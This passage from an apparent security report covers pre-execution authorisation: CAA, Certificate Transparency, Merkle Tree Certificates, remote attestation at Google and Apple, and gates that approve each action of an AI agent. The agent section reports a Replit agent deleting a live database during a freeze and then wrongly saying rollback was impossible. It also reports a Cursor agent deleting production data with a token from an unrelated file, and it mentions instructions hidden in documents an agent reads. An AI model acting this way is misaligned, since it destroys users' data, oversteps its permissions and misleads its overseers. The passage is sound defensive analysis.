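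Site owners can also restrict in advance which CAs may issue certificates for their domain names. They do this by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Since 2017, industry rules have required CAs to check for this record before issuing a certificate and to refuse if it lists only other CAs.

CAA is pre-execution authorisation, but the CA runs the check on itself. Browsers do not repeat it, partly because an owner may have changed the record since the CA issued the certificate. The record's value therefore depends on the CA:

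| Situation | CAA record | Certificate Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster tries to deceive an honest CA | The CA refuses if the record excludes it | The owner can find the certificate in a log |
| A dishonest or hacked CA issues a certificate and logs it | No protection | The owner can find the certificate in a log |
| A dishonest or hacked CA does not log the certificate | No protection | Browsers that require timestamps reject it |
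| A dishonest CA has the help of two log operators | No protection | Browsers accept it, and discovery depends on someone obtaining the certificate or comparing checkpoints |

At DigiNotar, the intruder had full administrative rights on the CA servers and could have skipped a CAA check. If logging had been compulsory, browsers would have rejected unlogged certificates, and Google could have seen logged ones from about 11 July, 48 days before the Gmail user's warning. The investigators could also have found the 198 missing certificates in a record that the intruder could not edit.

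CAA is still useful against ordinary fraud because it can prevent a false certificate from being issued, before anyone is harmed. An owner who finds a false certificate in a log has to get it revoked while an attacker may already be using it.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at 1.1.1.1, which devices use to convert website names into numeric addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a CA based in Croatia, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Most of the domain names on the certificates were unregistered, which indicates that Fina had not checked who controlled them.

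Fina put the certificates in public logs. It revoked five within 33 minutes of issuing them, but the other seven stayed valid for nine to 102 days. A post on a discussion forum drew attention to the certificates on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first. Two days later, Zhang reported on a public mailing list that three were still valid (*Incident Report*, 2025).

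Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns its customers about this kind of certificate, but it admitted to three failures in monitoring certificates for its own domains and addresses. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare had not filtered the alerts well enough for staff to review them by hand, and there were so many that it had not turned them on for all its domains. Staff also misjudged two direct reports, on 2 and 3 September, before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team.

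The response was quick once that team had read the message. Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 on 3 September, Microsoft told Cloudflare that evening that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last of them at 06:33 the next morning, about 18 hours after the incident was declared. The evidence had been publicly available for eighteen months before the response began.

Part of the delay comes from the number of certificates to check. Benjamin and colleagues cite a rate of about 444,000 new certificates an hour across all CAs in June 2025. Software has to pick out the few that matter, and if its rules have a gap, a certificate can go unnoticed indefinitely. Domain owners do most of this checking, or pay for it, even though the CA made the mistake.

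A CAA record would not have helped, because CAA covers domain names, not numeric addresses. Nothing forced Fina to log the certificates either, since browsers require timestamps from public logs but most programs that connect to DNS services do not. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one".

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Accreditation decisions made years earlier had therefore protected many users before anyone noticed the mistake.

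### Certificates that exist only in a log

In Certificate Transparency, a CA signs a certificate and gets promises from others to log it. Merkle Tree Certificates reverse the order. The CA first adds the certificate's details to its own log, signs a checkpoint, and sends the new state of the log to outside signers. They check that entries have only been added, then add their own signatures. The finished certificate contains an inclusion proof, which shows that its entry is in a particular part of the log's tree, and the signatures on that part. The website can therefore prove that its certificate is in the log, rather than present a promise to log it.

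The main motive was signature size. Quantum computers may one day break the signatures that certificates now use, and the quantum-resistant replacements are much larger. A current signature can take 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420. A certificate with two timestamps needs three signatures, which would total 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply switching to the new signatures would push the opening exchange between browser and website past 10 kilobytes and break about 5 percent of connections.

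The new design also has a compact form with no signatures at all. Browsers receive a CA's recent tree fingerprints in advance through regular updates, and the website sends only an inclusion proof that leads to one of them. Benjamin and colleagues estimate the sizes for a CA that issues 4.4 million certificates an hour:

| Form of certificate | Certificates in the tree | Inclusion proof | Signatures |
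|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with a checkpoint every 2 seconds | About 2,500 | 12 hashes, 384 bytes | From the CA and outside signers |
| Compact, with an hourly update | About 4.4 million | 23 hashes, 736 bytes | None |

If certificates last seven days, the browser has to store about 11 kilobytes of fingerprints for each CA. A new site uses the full form until the next hourly fingerprint has reached its visitors' browsers. Browsers that miss updates still need the full form.

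Ahmed, in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome*, writes that nobody can issue such a certificate without it appearing in a publicly verifiable log. But the draft standard notes that a CA could build a correct tree and refuse to publish some entries, and that witnesses that check only consistency would still sign it. A browser that requires a mirror's signature avoids this, because a mirror cannot sign for entries it has never received. A program that checks only the CA's signature has no assurance that anyone else can see the certificate.

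A hidden entry still leaves a gap at a known position in the log. The certificate's serial number includes that position, so browsers can block the certificate without knowing what it contains. DigiNotar's investigators, by contrast, knew the names on 198 certificates but not the serial numbers needed to revoke them.

The design can fail in new ways. If a CA loses data and accidentally signs two conflicting versions of its log, honest outside signers may be unable to approve further entries, and the CA has to start a new log. CAs may also delete entries some time after they expire, so a monitor has to read them before then. Monitors no longer need to download a certificate several times, because each one appears in only one log. But Benjamin and colleagues state that the design does not prevent a CA from issuing an unauthorised certificate, so site owners still have to watch the logs.

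Merkle Tree Certificates were still experimental in late 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had reached the eighth revision of its draft on 1 November (IETF, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*) but had not adopted it as a standard. Chrome and Cloudflare were testing about 1,000 of the certificates on live traffic, each with an ordinary certificate as a fallback. Google (2026) said in February that it had no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures in Chrome's list of trusted CAs. This puts pressure on CAs to adopt Merkle Tree Certificates.

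Google plans to invite established operators of Certificate Transparency logs in early 2027 to help launch public Merkle Tree Certificates, and to settle the rules for admitting other CAs to a new quantum-resistant list in the third quarter (The Hacker News, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, chose Merkle Tree Certificates in June 2026 and has since received more than €1 million for the work from the Sovereign Tech Agency (Newsroom America).

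Cloudflare is also becoming a CA. It plans to issue Merkle Tree Certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four root programmes, the bodies that decide which CAs browsers and operating systems trust (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Cloudflare already runs public logs and a monitor, so its certificates will be independently checked only if browsers require signatures from organisations it does not control.

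## Proving what software is before it runs, at Google and Apple

A web certificate establishes which site a browser has reached, but not what software the site's server is running. People who send private data to a server normally have to trust its owner about that. Remote attestation provides signed evidence from the server's hardware instead. Apple uses it so that an iPhone can refuse to send a request to a server whose software is missing from a public log. Google runs a related check on its own software so that an employee acting alone cannot run unreviewed code on users' data.

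### Attester, verifier and relying party

The IETF's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary. The attester is the machine whose software is in question, the verifier assesses the evidence about that software, and the relying party has to decide whether to deal with the machine.

Suppose the wholesaler's bank accepts payment orders only from an accounts server that runs approved software:

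1. The bank's verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the server, isolated from the accounts software, collects measurements, which are fingerprints of the programs the server has loaded.
3. The protected part signs the measurements and the nonce with an attestation key that ordinary software cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate in which the hardware's manufacturer vouches for the key. It checks the nonce, so that nobody can replay last month's evidence, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
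5. The verifier signs a result, and the bank's payment system applies its own rules to decide whether to accept orders from the server.

Only the last step is authorisation. Birkholz and colleagues separate it from the rest because a machine in good condition may still not be entitled to access. A company might want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The relying party assumes that a machine does not comply until it receives a valid result, so it refuses access if the verifier is unreachable.

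The server can also keep the verifier's result and show it to several relying parties, much as a traveller shows a passport. This avoids repeated checks, but the result describes the server as it was when the verifier examined it.

### How the measurements combine

A computer starts in layers. A small program in read-only memory (ROM) starts the bootloader, the bootloader starts the kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In a measured boot, each layer measures the next one before starting it. The hardware stores the outcome in a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend it, according to this rule:

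new register value = hash(old register value joined with measurement)

The table applies the toy function from the hash chain, with its multiplier of 31 and divisor of 97, to a register that starts at 0. The last two columns show the results if someone alters the kernel, changing its measurement from 17 to 18.

| Step | Measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register after the change |
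|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROM measures the bootloader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | 17 | 27 | 18 | 28 |
| Kernel measures the accounts program | 58 | 22 | 58 | 53 |

The verifier expects 22 but receives 53. By the time the altered kernel starts running, the register already contains 28, and the kernel cannot remove its own measurement. It could instead report a false measurement for the accounts program. In the toy version, reporting 27 instead of 58 would produce the expected 22, because 31 × 28 + 27 = 895, which leaves a remainder of 22. With SHA-256, nobody could find such a value.

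An altered bootloader could report 17 for an altered kernel, but the ROM has already measured the bootloader. Nothing measures the ROM, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's statement that the ROM is sound.

The verifier can tell from a register value of 53 that something has changed, but not which component. Machines therefore usually send the individual measurements as well, and the verifier recomputes the register value from them. This also shortens the list of approved values. If each of the three components has two approved versions, the register has eight valid final values, but the verifier needs to store only six measurements.

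### What a job at Google has to show

Google's servers run under a system called Borg, which launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. Borg launches about 6,600 of them a second, far too many for people to approve individually. Instead, people at Google review each code change once, and software then checks at deployment that the program came from reviewed code.

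The check is called Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB. When Google (2019) announced its paper on BAB, it credited the check with reducing insider risk and making its systems more uniform. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the normal path from an engineer's change to a running program:

1. An engineer writes the change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
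2. A build system that is isolated from the engineers turns the source code into a program. It signs a record, called provenance, of the sources, the build settings and the hash of the result.
3. Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program as a job under that service's identity.
4. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the job meets the service's policy. By default, the code must come from the checked-in source, BAB must be able to trace the program back to that source, and the job's settings must have gone through the same review.
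5. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate, which it uses to prove its identity to other services. If it fails, Borg does not start it.

The rule on settings matters because a setting can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can. Knight Capital's losses began when new code reused an old flag.

Lees and Chuvakin use "attestation" for a signature confirming that a program has passed one stage, such as the build or a security scan. Such a signature is evidence of where a program came from, while remote attestation is evidence of what a machine has loaded. An operator who worries about both unreviewed programs and tampered servers needs both kinds of evidence, because a reviewed program can end up on a tampered server, and remote attestation can accurately identify a program that nobody has reviewed.

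### An engineer acting alone

Suppose an engineer on a mail service wants to copy a user's messages. He has several options:

| Attempt | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Add copying code to the mail program | A second engineer has to approve the change |
| Build an altered program on his own computer | The program has no signed provenance from the build system |
| Start the approved program with settings that send messages elsewhere | The settings need review too |
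| Loosen the service's policy | A policy change is a code change and needs review |
| Use the emergency override | The job runs, but the service's team and Google's central security team receive a notice |

A thief who has stolen the engineer's password faces the same obstacles. BAB applies even when the requester has permission to deploy jobs. It enforces a form of dual authorisation without requiring a second person to be present at each launch.

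BAB protects only against access through new or altered programs. If the engineer can already open messages with an approved support tool, BAB will not stop them. Google says it uses BAB alongside other limits on access. A check on a program's origin would also have allowed the NSA's own tools that Snowden used for bulk downloading.

Like any dual authorisation, BAB is vulnerable to collusion and careless approval. Google checks that importing a piece of open-source code is appropriate, but it often cannot review every change by outside developers as it reviews changes to its own code. Human review before deployment is also impractical for some work, such as the many small experiments in machine learning, and Google uses alternative controls for that work.

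The build system is another attractive target, because someone who controlled it could sign false provenance for any program. Lees and Chuvakin argue that several separate requirements limit this kind of damage. If an attacker takes over the security scanner, for example, the policy can still require signatures from the build system and the testers.

### Blocking, daily checks and the emergency override

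BAB blocks a job only at deployment. After that, a process compares running jobs with the current policies at least once a day. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to decide what to do. Some services have permission to opt out of blocking and rely on these alerts alone.

The difference could be large for private data. A forbidden job that starts just after one daily check might run for almost 24 hours before the next. At 10 megabytes a second, it could copy about 860 gigabytes in that time, and the alert would not undo the copying.

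The emergency override exists for outages, when waiting for a review may prolong the harm. It also lets engineers deploy a repair when BAB itself has broken down, which they couldn't do if BAB blocked every deployment whenever it failed. The developer must give a reason, which BAB logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code so that investigators can later see exactly what ran. As in other break-the-glass schemes, the alert goes out only as the action begins.

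Google first ran Binary Authorization in a dry-run mode, which logged violations without blocking anything. During that time, according to Lees and Chuvakin, the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually starts new projects with blocking switched on, after a brief trial to check that the rules are correct.

Lees and Chuvakin still advise organisations new to the method to begin with a dry run. A dry run lets an organisation estimate how often the gate would stop a good job before a stop costs it money.

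All this is Google's description of its own system. Neither Lees and Chuvakin nor Google Cloud reports how often engineers use the override or how many services have exemptions. An outsider would need both numbers to judge how much protection BAB gives in practice.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets users' devices make the check. The service, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The AI model has to read the request, so Apple cannot use end-to-end encryption, which would hide the contents from its servers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises instead that nobody but the user can access the data, not even Apple's administrators, and that the server keeps nothing after it replies.

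Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to find out whether it follows the published design. One of their test requests asked the Notes app to summarise a text. Their findings and Apple's description together give the path of such a request:

1. The device decides whether its own model can do the work. It can proofread a text by itself, but it sends a summary to the cloud. It does not tell the user which it has chosen.
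2. The device takes a one-time token from a batch it obtained earlier. The token shows that it may use the service. Apple issues tokens with blind signatures, which let it recognise a valid token later without knowing which device received it.
3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, offers the device a small group of them. It has no information about who is asking.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation. It rejects any server whose measurements do not match a release in Apple's public log.
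5. The device encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it. It sends the request through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the device's internet address but not the text.
6. A gateway at Apple checks the token and passes the request on. One of the chosen servers decrypts the text, writes the summary, returns it and deletes the data.

The server is the attester here, and the device is both verifier and relying party. As with browsers that reject unlogged certificates, the check runs where the staff who run the servers cannot control it. Apple also writes the device's software, so users still have to trust that an update will not remove the check.

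Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers limits the damage from a break-in. If the service had 1,000 servers and each device encrypted its request for 10 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could read about 1 percent of requests. The attacker could not choose whose requests to read, because the load balancer selects the servers without information about who sent the request.

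Apple also left remote login, a debugging mode and general-purpose logging out of its servers, though administrators normally depend on these tools. Only predefined measurements and log entries can leave the servers. The servers encrypt stored data with keys that change at every restart, which makes the old data unreadable.

These choices make Apple rely almost entirely on prior control. A detailed log of every request, which protects a bank, would leak information about Apple's users. Without one, investigators of a breach could establish which software had been running, but would have little means of finding out whose requests it had exposed.

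### Who inspects the published software

A match with the log shows that a server is running a release Apple has committed to publishing, but not that the release protects users' data. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, Apple invites anyone to investigate that. A researcher with a suitable Mac can download each release, run it in a simulated server, alter it and check that the log is consistent. Apple also publishes source code for some important components. It offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that takes control of a server, and up to $250,000 for one that reaches a user's request data.

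Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. A device could therefore send private data to a release that no outsider had yet seen, in which case the inspection would be an audit of software already in use. The log prevents Apple from quietly substituting a cleaner version afterwards.

Dittmar and colleagues describe the work as hard because the published programs lack symbols, the names that help a reader make sense of machine code. Researchers also cannot rebuild the programs from source and compare fingerprints, so they cannot confirm that the published source code matches the programs Apple runs.

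The team altered the tokens on their own devices and checked whether the service still replied. A one-time token worked between two and five times. Tokens from two different Macs worked together, although Apple's documentation describes a check that each one-time token derives from the device's longer-lived token. The server also accepted a longer-lived token after the team overwrote its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature, but the check seems to be switched off.

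These faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. They do not by themselves expose anyone's request to an attacker, who would still need a valid one-time token. They matter more as evidence about inspection, because in each case the running service differed from its name, documentation or source code, and outsiders had to experiment with live servers to discover the difference.

Each one-time token comes with a random value, called a salt, that can link it to the longer-lived token. Someone with both tokens and the salt could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the server that processes the request, so this part of the privacy promise depends on that server's software working correctly.

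The team also found that replies did not depend on a user's earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers deleting everything, though a server could store requests without using them in replies.

### Apple's software on Google's servers

Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple in January that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini models. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* added that some of the work would move to Google's data centres. The servers there use NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX, a feature that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server. Google Cloud's Titan chip checks that each server starts correctly.

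Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, but it no longer makes the chips or runs the building. It has added two safeguards to compensate. One is an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, so that nobody can add one unnoticed. The other requires attestation for components that could leak user data to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a thief with one vendor's key would also need the other's. But both chips are in the same server, so someone who can open it may be able to attack both.

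Apple announced the extension before all the protections were in place. In Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says of users' requests, "They're never accessible to anyone." Apple was more cautious in its technical announcement, which said that the version on Google's servers would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview, as Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) also noted.

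Apple promised to publish all the programs for the Google servers and to let researchers in its bounty scheme use live servers in a special research mode. This access would help with faults that a simulation on a Mac cannot reproduce.

### Approved code can still do the wrong thing

Knight's eighth server was running genuine Knight software when it began sending unwanted orders. If the firm had used attestation with a list that still included the old version, the server would have passed. A list with only the new version would have exposed the faulty installation before the market opened, and would also have caught the other seven servers when staff put the old code back on them. But checking software against a list of approved programs cannot show whether a particular order makes sense.

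The gap is wider for AI agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document the agent reads. The agent may then misuse its permitted tools, while every measurement of its software stays the same.

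Ordinary programs can also change after the check. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. In the boot example, an intruder who exploits a flaw in the running accounts program may never load a new file, in which case the register will stay at 22. A fresh nonce would not help, because it shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may date from start-up.

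Apple reduces this danger by blocking the server from loading new code after it starts and by regularly clearing the memory areas that handle users' data, but neither measure removes the flaw that let the intruder in.

### Keys inside the hardware

Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign false evidence that a doctored machine is running approved software. Some manufacturers generate keys elsewhere and copy them onto the device before it leaves the factory, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who steals a key during the copying can forge evidence. Generating the key inside the device avoids the copying, but the manufacturer must still make sure that it certifies the right key.

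In 2025 researchers published attacks that let a person with physical access to a server extract secrets, including attestation keys, from the protected areas of widely used processors. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to withstand such physical attacks.

The reply may satisfy a company that guards its own machines, but it is less reassuring for customers who rent a server and want protection from the people who run the data centre.

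Apple counts a skilled attacker with physical access among the threats to Private Cloud Compute. For its own servers, it photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each machine and fits a switch that detects if it is opened. Each server receives its certificate only after several Apple teams have checked it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. For the Google servers, Apple says it does not rely solely on the processors' protected areas.

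### Start-up checks, updates and outside labour

A check at start-up adds little time per action because it runs once for many actions. Suppose measuring and verifying a server takes 10 seconds, and the server then handles a million requests before it restarts. The check adds 10 millionths of a second per request. A rule that took one millisecond to evaluate for every request would need 1,000 seconds in total, a hundred times as long. However, the rule could block a single harmful request among the million, which the start-up check cannot do because it finishes before any request arrives.

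Changing a single character of the software changes its fingerprint, so the operator has to add a new fingerprint to the approved list with every update. It must do this before any server installs the update, or users' devices will not connect. It must later remove the old fingerprint, or an attacker could run an outdated version with a known flaw and still pass the check. If the new version goes on the list on Monday and the last server installs it on Thursday, the flawed version remains acceptable for three days.

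The main drawback of Google's checks is the time they take its engineers, but they also save some compliance work. US law requires controls over the systems that produce a company's financial reports, and Google's staff used to verify many of these controls by hand. BAB now performs many of the checks, so the compliance team can cover more services.

Private Cloud Compute relies on outside researchers to inspect its software, and they may earn nothing unless they find a serious fault. If five researchers need four weeks to examine each release and Apple issues one every two weeks, keeping up would take ten researchers working full time. Researchers would have much less to do if Apple published the full source code and they could rebuild the programs from it, because after the first inspection they could concentrate on the lines that had changed.

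## AI agents that need permission for each action

A check at start-up can establish which program is running, but an AI agent chooses most of its actions after it has started. A coding agent reads a developer's request, writes software and runs commands, and nobody knows in advance which commands it will run. A gate can instead examine each command before it runs. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents working without such a gate deleted two companies' live databases.

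### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent made by Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's instructions also included "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

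The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. The agent could still delete data from the live database, and nothing between the two blocked the command. A gate could have blocked the command because it would delete data from a live database during a freeze, without any information about the agent's reasons.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

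The second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April 2026, and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

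To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

Crane published his account about 30 hours later, while Railway was still trying to recover the data. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the over-powerful token. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that nobody could restrict a Railway token, writing that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project, but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the volume's backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable,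 and Railway later recovered all the data.

That Saturday, before the recovery, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of three months of bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Cursor and Railway could each have run a gate, but each had only part of the information. Cursor could see that the agent was working on a staging task and was about to delete something with a token from an unrelated file. The command identified the volume only by a code, so Cursor could not tell from it that the volume held live data. Railway could have looked up what the volume was for, but it received a valid token and could not know about the staging task. Abdelwahab notes that the request looked the same as one from an ordinary automated script.

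Railway's website had a safeguard that delayed each deletion for 48 hours so that the customer could cancel it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway therefore did not meet Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback and began work on a planning-only mode for its agent. Most of these changes restrict what an agent can reach or make its mistakes reversible, as Povey's optimistic scheme did. They do little to make agents ask permission for individual actions.

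### From proposal to execution

Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to maintain its invoice database, and the agent submits a request to delete some old test invoices. A complete gate would handle the request in seven steps.

1. Exact proposal. The agent submits the tool, the operation, the database and every argument. A description such as "clean up the invoices" is not enough. If the command runs a script, the request must include the script's contents, or the agent could change them after approval.
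2. Policy decision. The gate compares the request with its rules and refuses anything that no rule allows.
3. Binding. The gate signs an approval that contains a fingerprint of the request. If the agent changes one argument, the fingerprints no longer match. The approval also names the agent and the version of the rules, so another agent cannot use it.
4. Expiry and single use. The approval contains a time limit and a nonce that the gate accepts only once. Otherwise, the agent could repeat an approved payment.
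5. Recheck. The component that carries out the command, the executor, computes the fingerprint again and checks that the target is still the one in the approval.
6. Separate credentials. Only the executor has the database password. The agent cannot avoid the gate by connecting directly.
7. Refusal on failure. If the gate or the list of used nonces is unavailable, nothing runs. If the connection breaks after the executor has started, it must find out what happened before anyone asks for a new approval.

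Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, give a formal version of steps 1 to 4. Their fingerprint is

h = H(domain, tool, operation, resource, arguments)

where H is a hash function and the domain labels the kind of request. They require a single standard way of writing each request down, because two spellings of the same command would otherwise produce different fingerprints. If N is the set of nonces already used, the gate accepts an approval with nonce n and time t only when

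n is not in N, and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

The policy decision in step 2 may depend on facts that the agent should not supply. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) has independent services sign those facts. Before releasing new software, an agent declares the planned release and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements about the tests, the code review and the security scan. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse old test results. In his example, the gate permits the release only if the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, two reviewers approved it, no review comments remain open and the scan found no serious flaws.

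A valid approval does not prove that the executor ran the approved request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as a basic limit of their method. Their prototype uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agent show that a request meets a policy without revealing private facts such as its user's clearance. The agent produces the proof before the action, so the proof cannot show what the executor does afterwards. They suggest using remote attestation or signed receipts from the executor to verify that it ran the approved request.

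### A target that changes after approval

The agent proposes to delete all draft invoices in a database called billing-test. A manager checks the request at 10:00 and approves it. At 10:03 a colleague releases a new version of the billing system by pointing the name billing-test at a different database. The executor runs the command at 10:04.

| | At approval, 10:00 | At execution, 10:04 |
|---|---|---|
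| Command | Delete draft invoices in billing-test | The same |
| Fingerprint of the command | As approved | The same |
| Database behind the name | db-417, a test copy | db-102, the live system |
| Invoices that match | 312 | 48,210 |

The fingerprint matches because nobody has changed the command, but the facts behind the approval have changed since it was given. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

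An expiry time of one minute would have stopped this deletion. But if the colleague had changed the name 30 seconds after approval and the deletion had run ten seconds later, the approval would still have been valid. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an expiry time limits the interval between approval and execution without removing it. For facts that can change abruptly, he recommends a short expiry time or another check immediately before execution.

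The approval is safer if it names db-417, the database's permanent identifier, and sets a maximum of 312 invoices. The executor would then find that the name points to db-102 and refuse the deletion. The invoices in db-417 could also change, so the executor should lock, count and delete the matching invoices within one transaction, a group of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. It makes the deletion final only if the count is within the limit. The count can match even when the invoices are different, so an approval for valuable data could also include a fingerprint of the invoice numbers.

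A gate outside Railway could not have used such a transaction, because the deletion was a single request to another company's system. Railway itself would have had to accept a condition with the request, such as "delete this volume only if no live service uses it", and check it.

### Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) combine a gate with a tamper-evident log, so that a reviewer can check whether every recorded action had permission. They divide the work among four components. The planner, the AI agent, proposes actions. The gateway allows or refuses them and signs its decisions. The effector carries out the allowed actions and is the only component with the credentials to do so. The recorder keeps the log.

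Each task has a contract that specifies who is acting, which kinds of action they may take, which version of the policy applies and when the permission expires. In Rhodes and Kang's example, a user asks an agent for a share's price over the past two weeks. The contract lets the agent fetch market prices. If the agent tries to place an order with a broker, the gateway blocks it and the recorder logs the refusal.

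Before an allowed action takes effect, the effector sends an event to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement. The event identifies the contract and the gateway's decision, and contains fingerprints of the action's inputs, the change the action makes and the previous event. The recorder signs the event and adds it to the hash chain.

A program called a validator later checks five conditions, which Rhodes and Kang call invariants:

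1. The task began with a signed permission under a contract that was valid and that nobody had revoked, and every action with an effect follows from that permission.
2. Each of those actions also has its own earlier approval from the gateway, which covers that kind of action, and the contract was still valid when the action happened.
3. Nothing that follows from a refusal has an effect.
4. The events form an unbroken hash chain, in order, with valid signatures.
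5. The fingerprint of each event's inputs matches the stored inputs, including the agent's version, the policy, the random numbers used and the replies from outside services. A reviewer needs these to replay the task.

If all five invariants hold and the record is well formed, the system can issue a signed certificate, which another task may require before it starts. The invariants cannot stop an action in progress, because the validator checks the record afterwards. Prevention depends on the gateway and on the effector alone holding the credentials.

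The proof that this works needs seven assumptions. Two concern cryptography: nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Two more require the gateway and the recorder to be sound, with their signing keys safe, and the proof covers only a system with a single gateway. The last three concern how the operator runs the system. Every effect must appear in the record, every input that influenced an action must be declared, and the recorder's clock must never run backwards. Rhodes and Kang give each of these three a probability of failure and show that

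chance of a false proof ≤ ε_record + ε_inputs + ε_clock + a negligible amount

where the negligible amount covers broken cryptography. If one task in 200 leaves an effect out of the record, ε_record alone is 0.5 percent, and stronger signatures will not reduce it.

The paper acknowledges that the final step of its proof mostly adds up the ways the system can fail. Its argument about completeness is more useful to an operator. If only the effector can make changes, and it always waits for the recorder, every change is recorded. PocketOS would have failed that condition, because a file on its computer contained a token that could delete the database. An agent could have used the token without creating an event, and the recorded events would still have passed all five checks.

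### Delay in two prototypes

Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, the company that built the prototype, and they tested it themselves on a single desktop-class computer. They compared calling a tool directly with calling it through their system. Each result is an average of 1,000 trials.

| Workload | Direct call | With Proof of Execution | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
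| Five linked steps | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| Batch of 50 in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The system added about 2.7 milliseconds each to the single action and the batch. The percentage increase is lower for the batch only because the batch takes longer to run. The gateway's decision took 1.1 milliseconds with a fairly simple policy, and would take longer with more rules.

Rhodes and Kang also tried to bypass the gateway and to alter the record, with 10,000 trials of each attack. The validator rejected every attempt. They point out that this confirms the mechanism works as designed but does not show that it is secure. They did not test an attacker with a stolen signing key.

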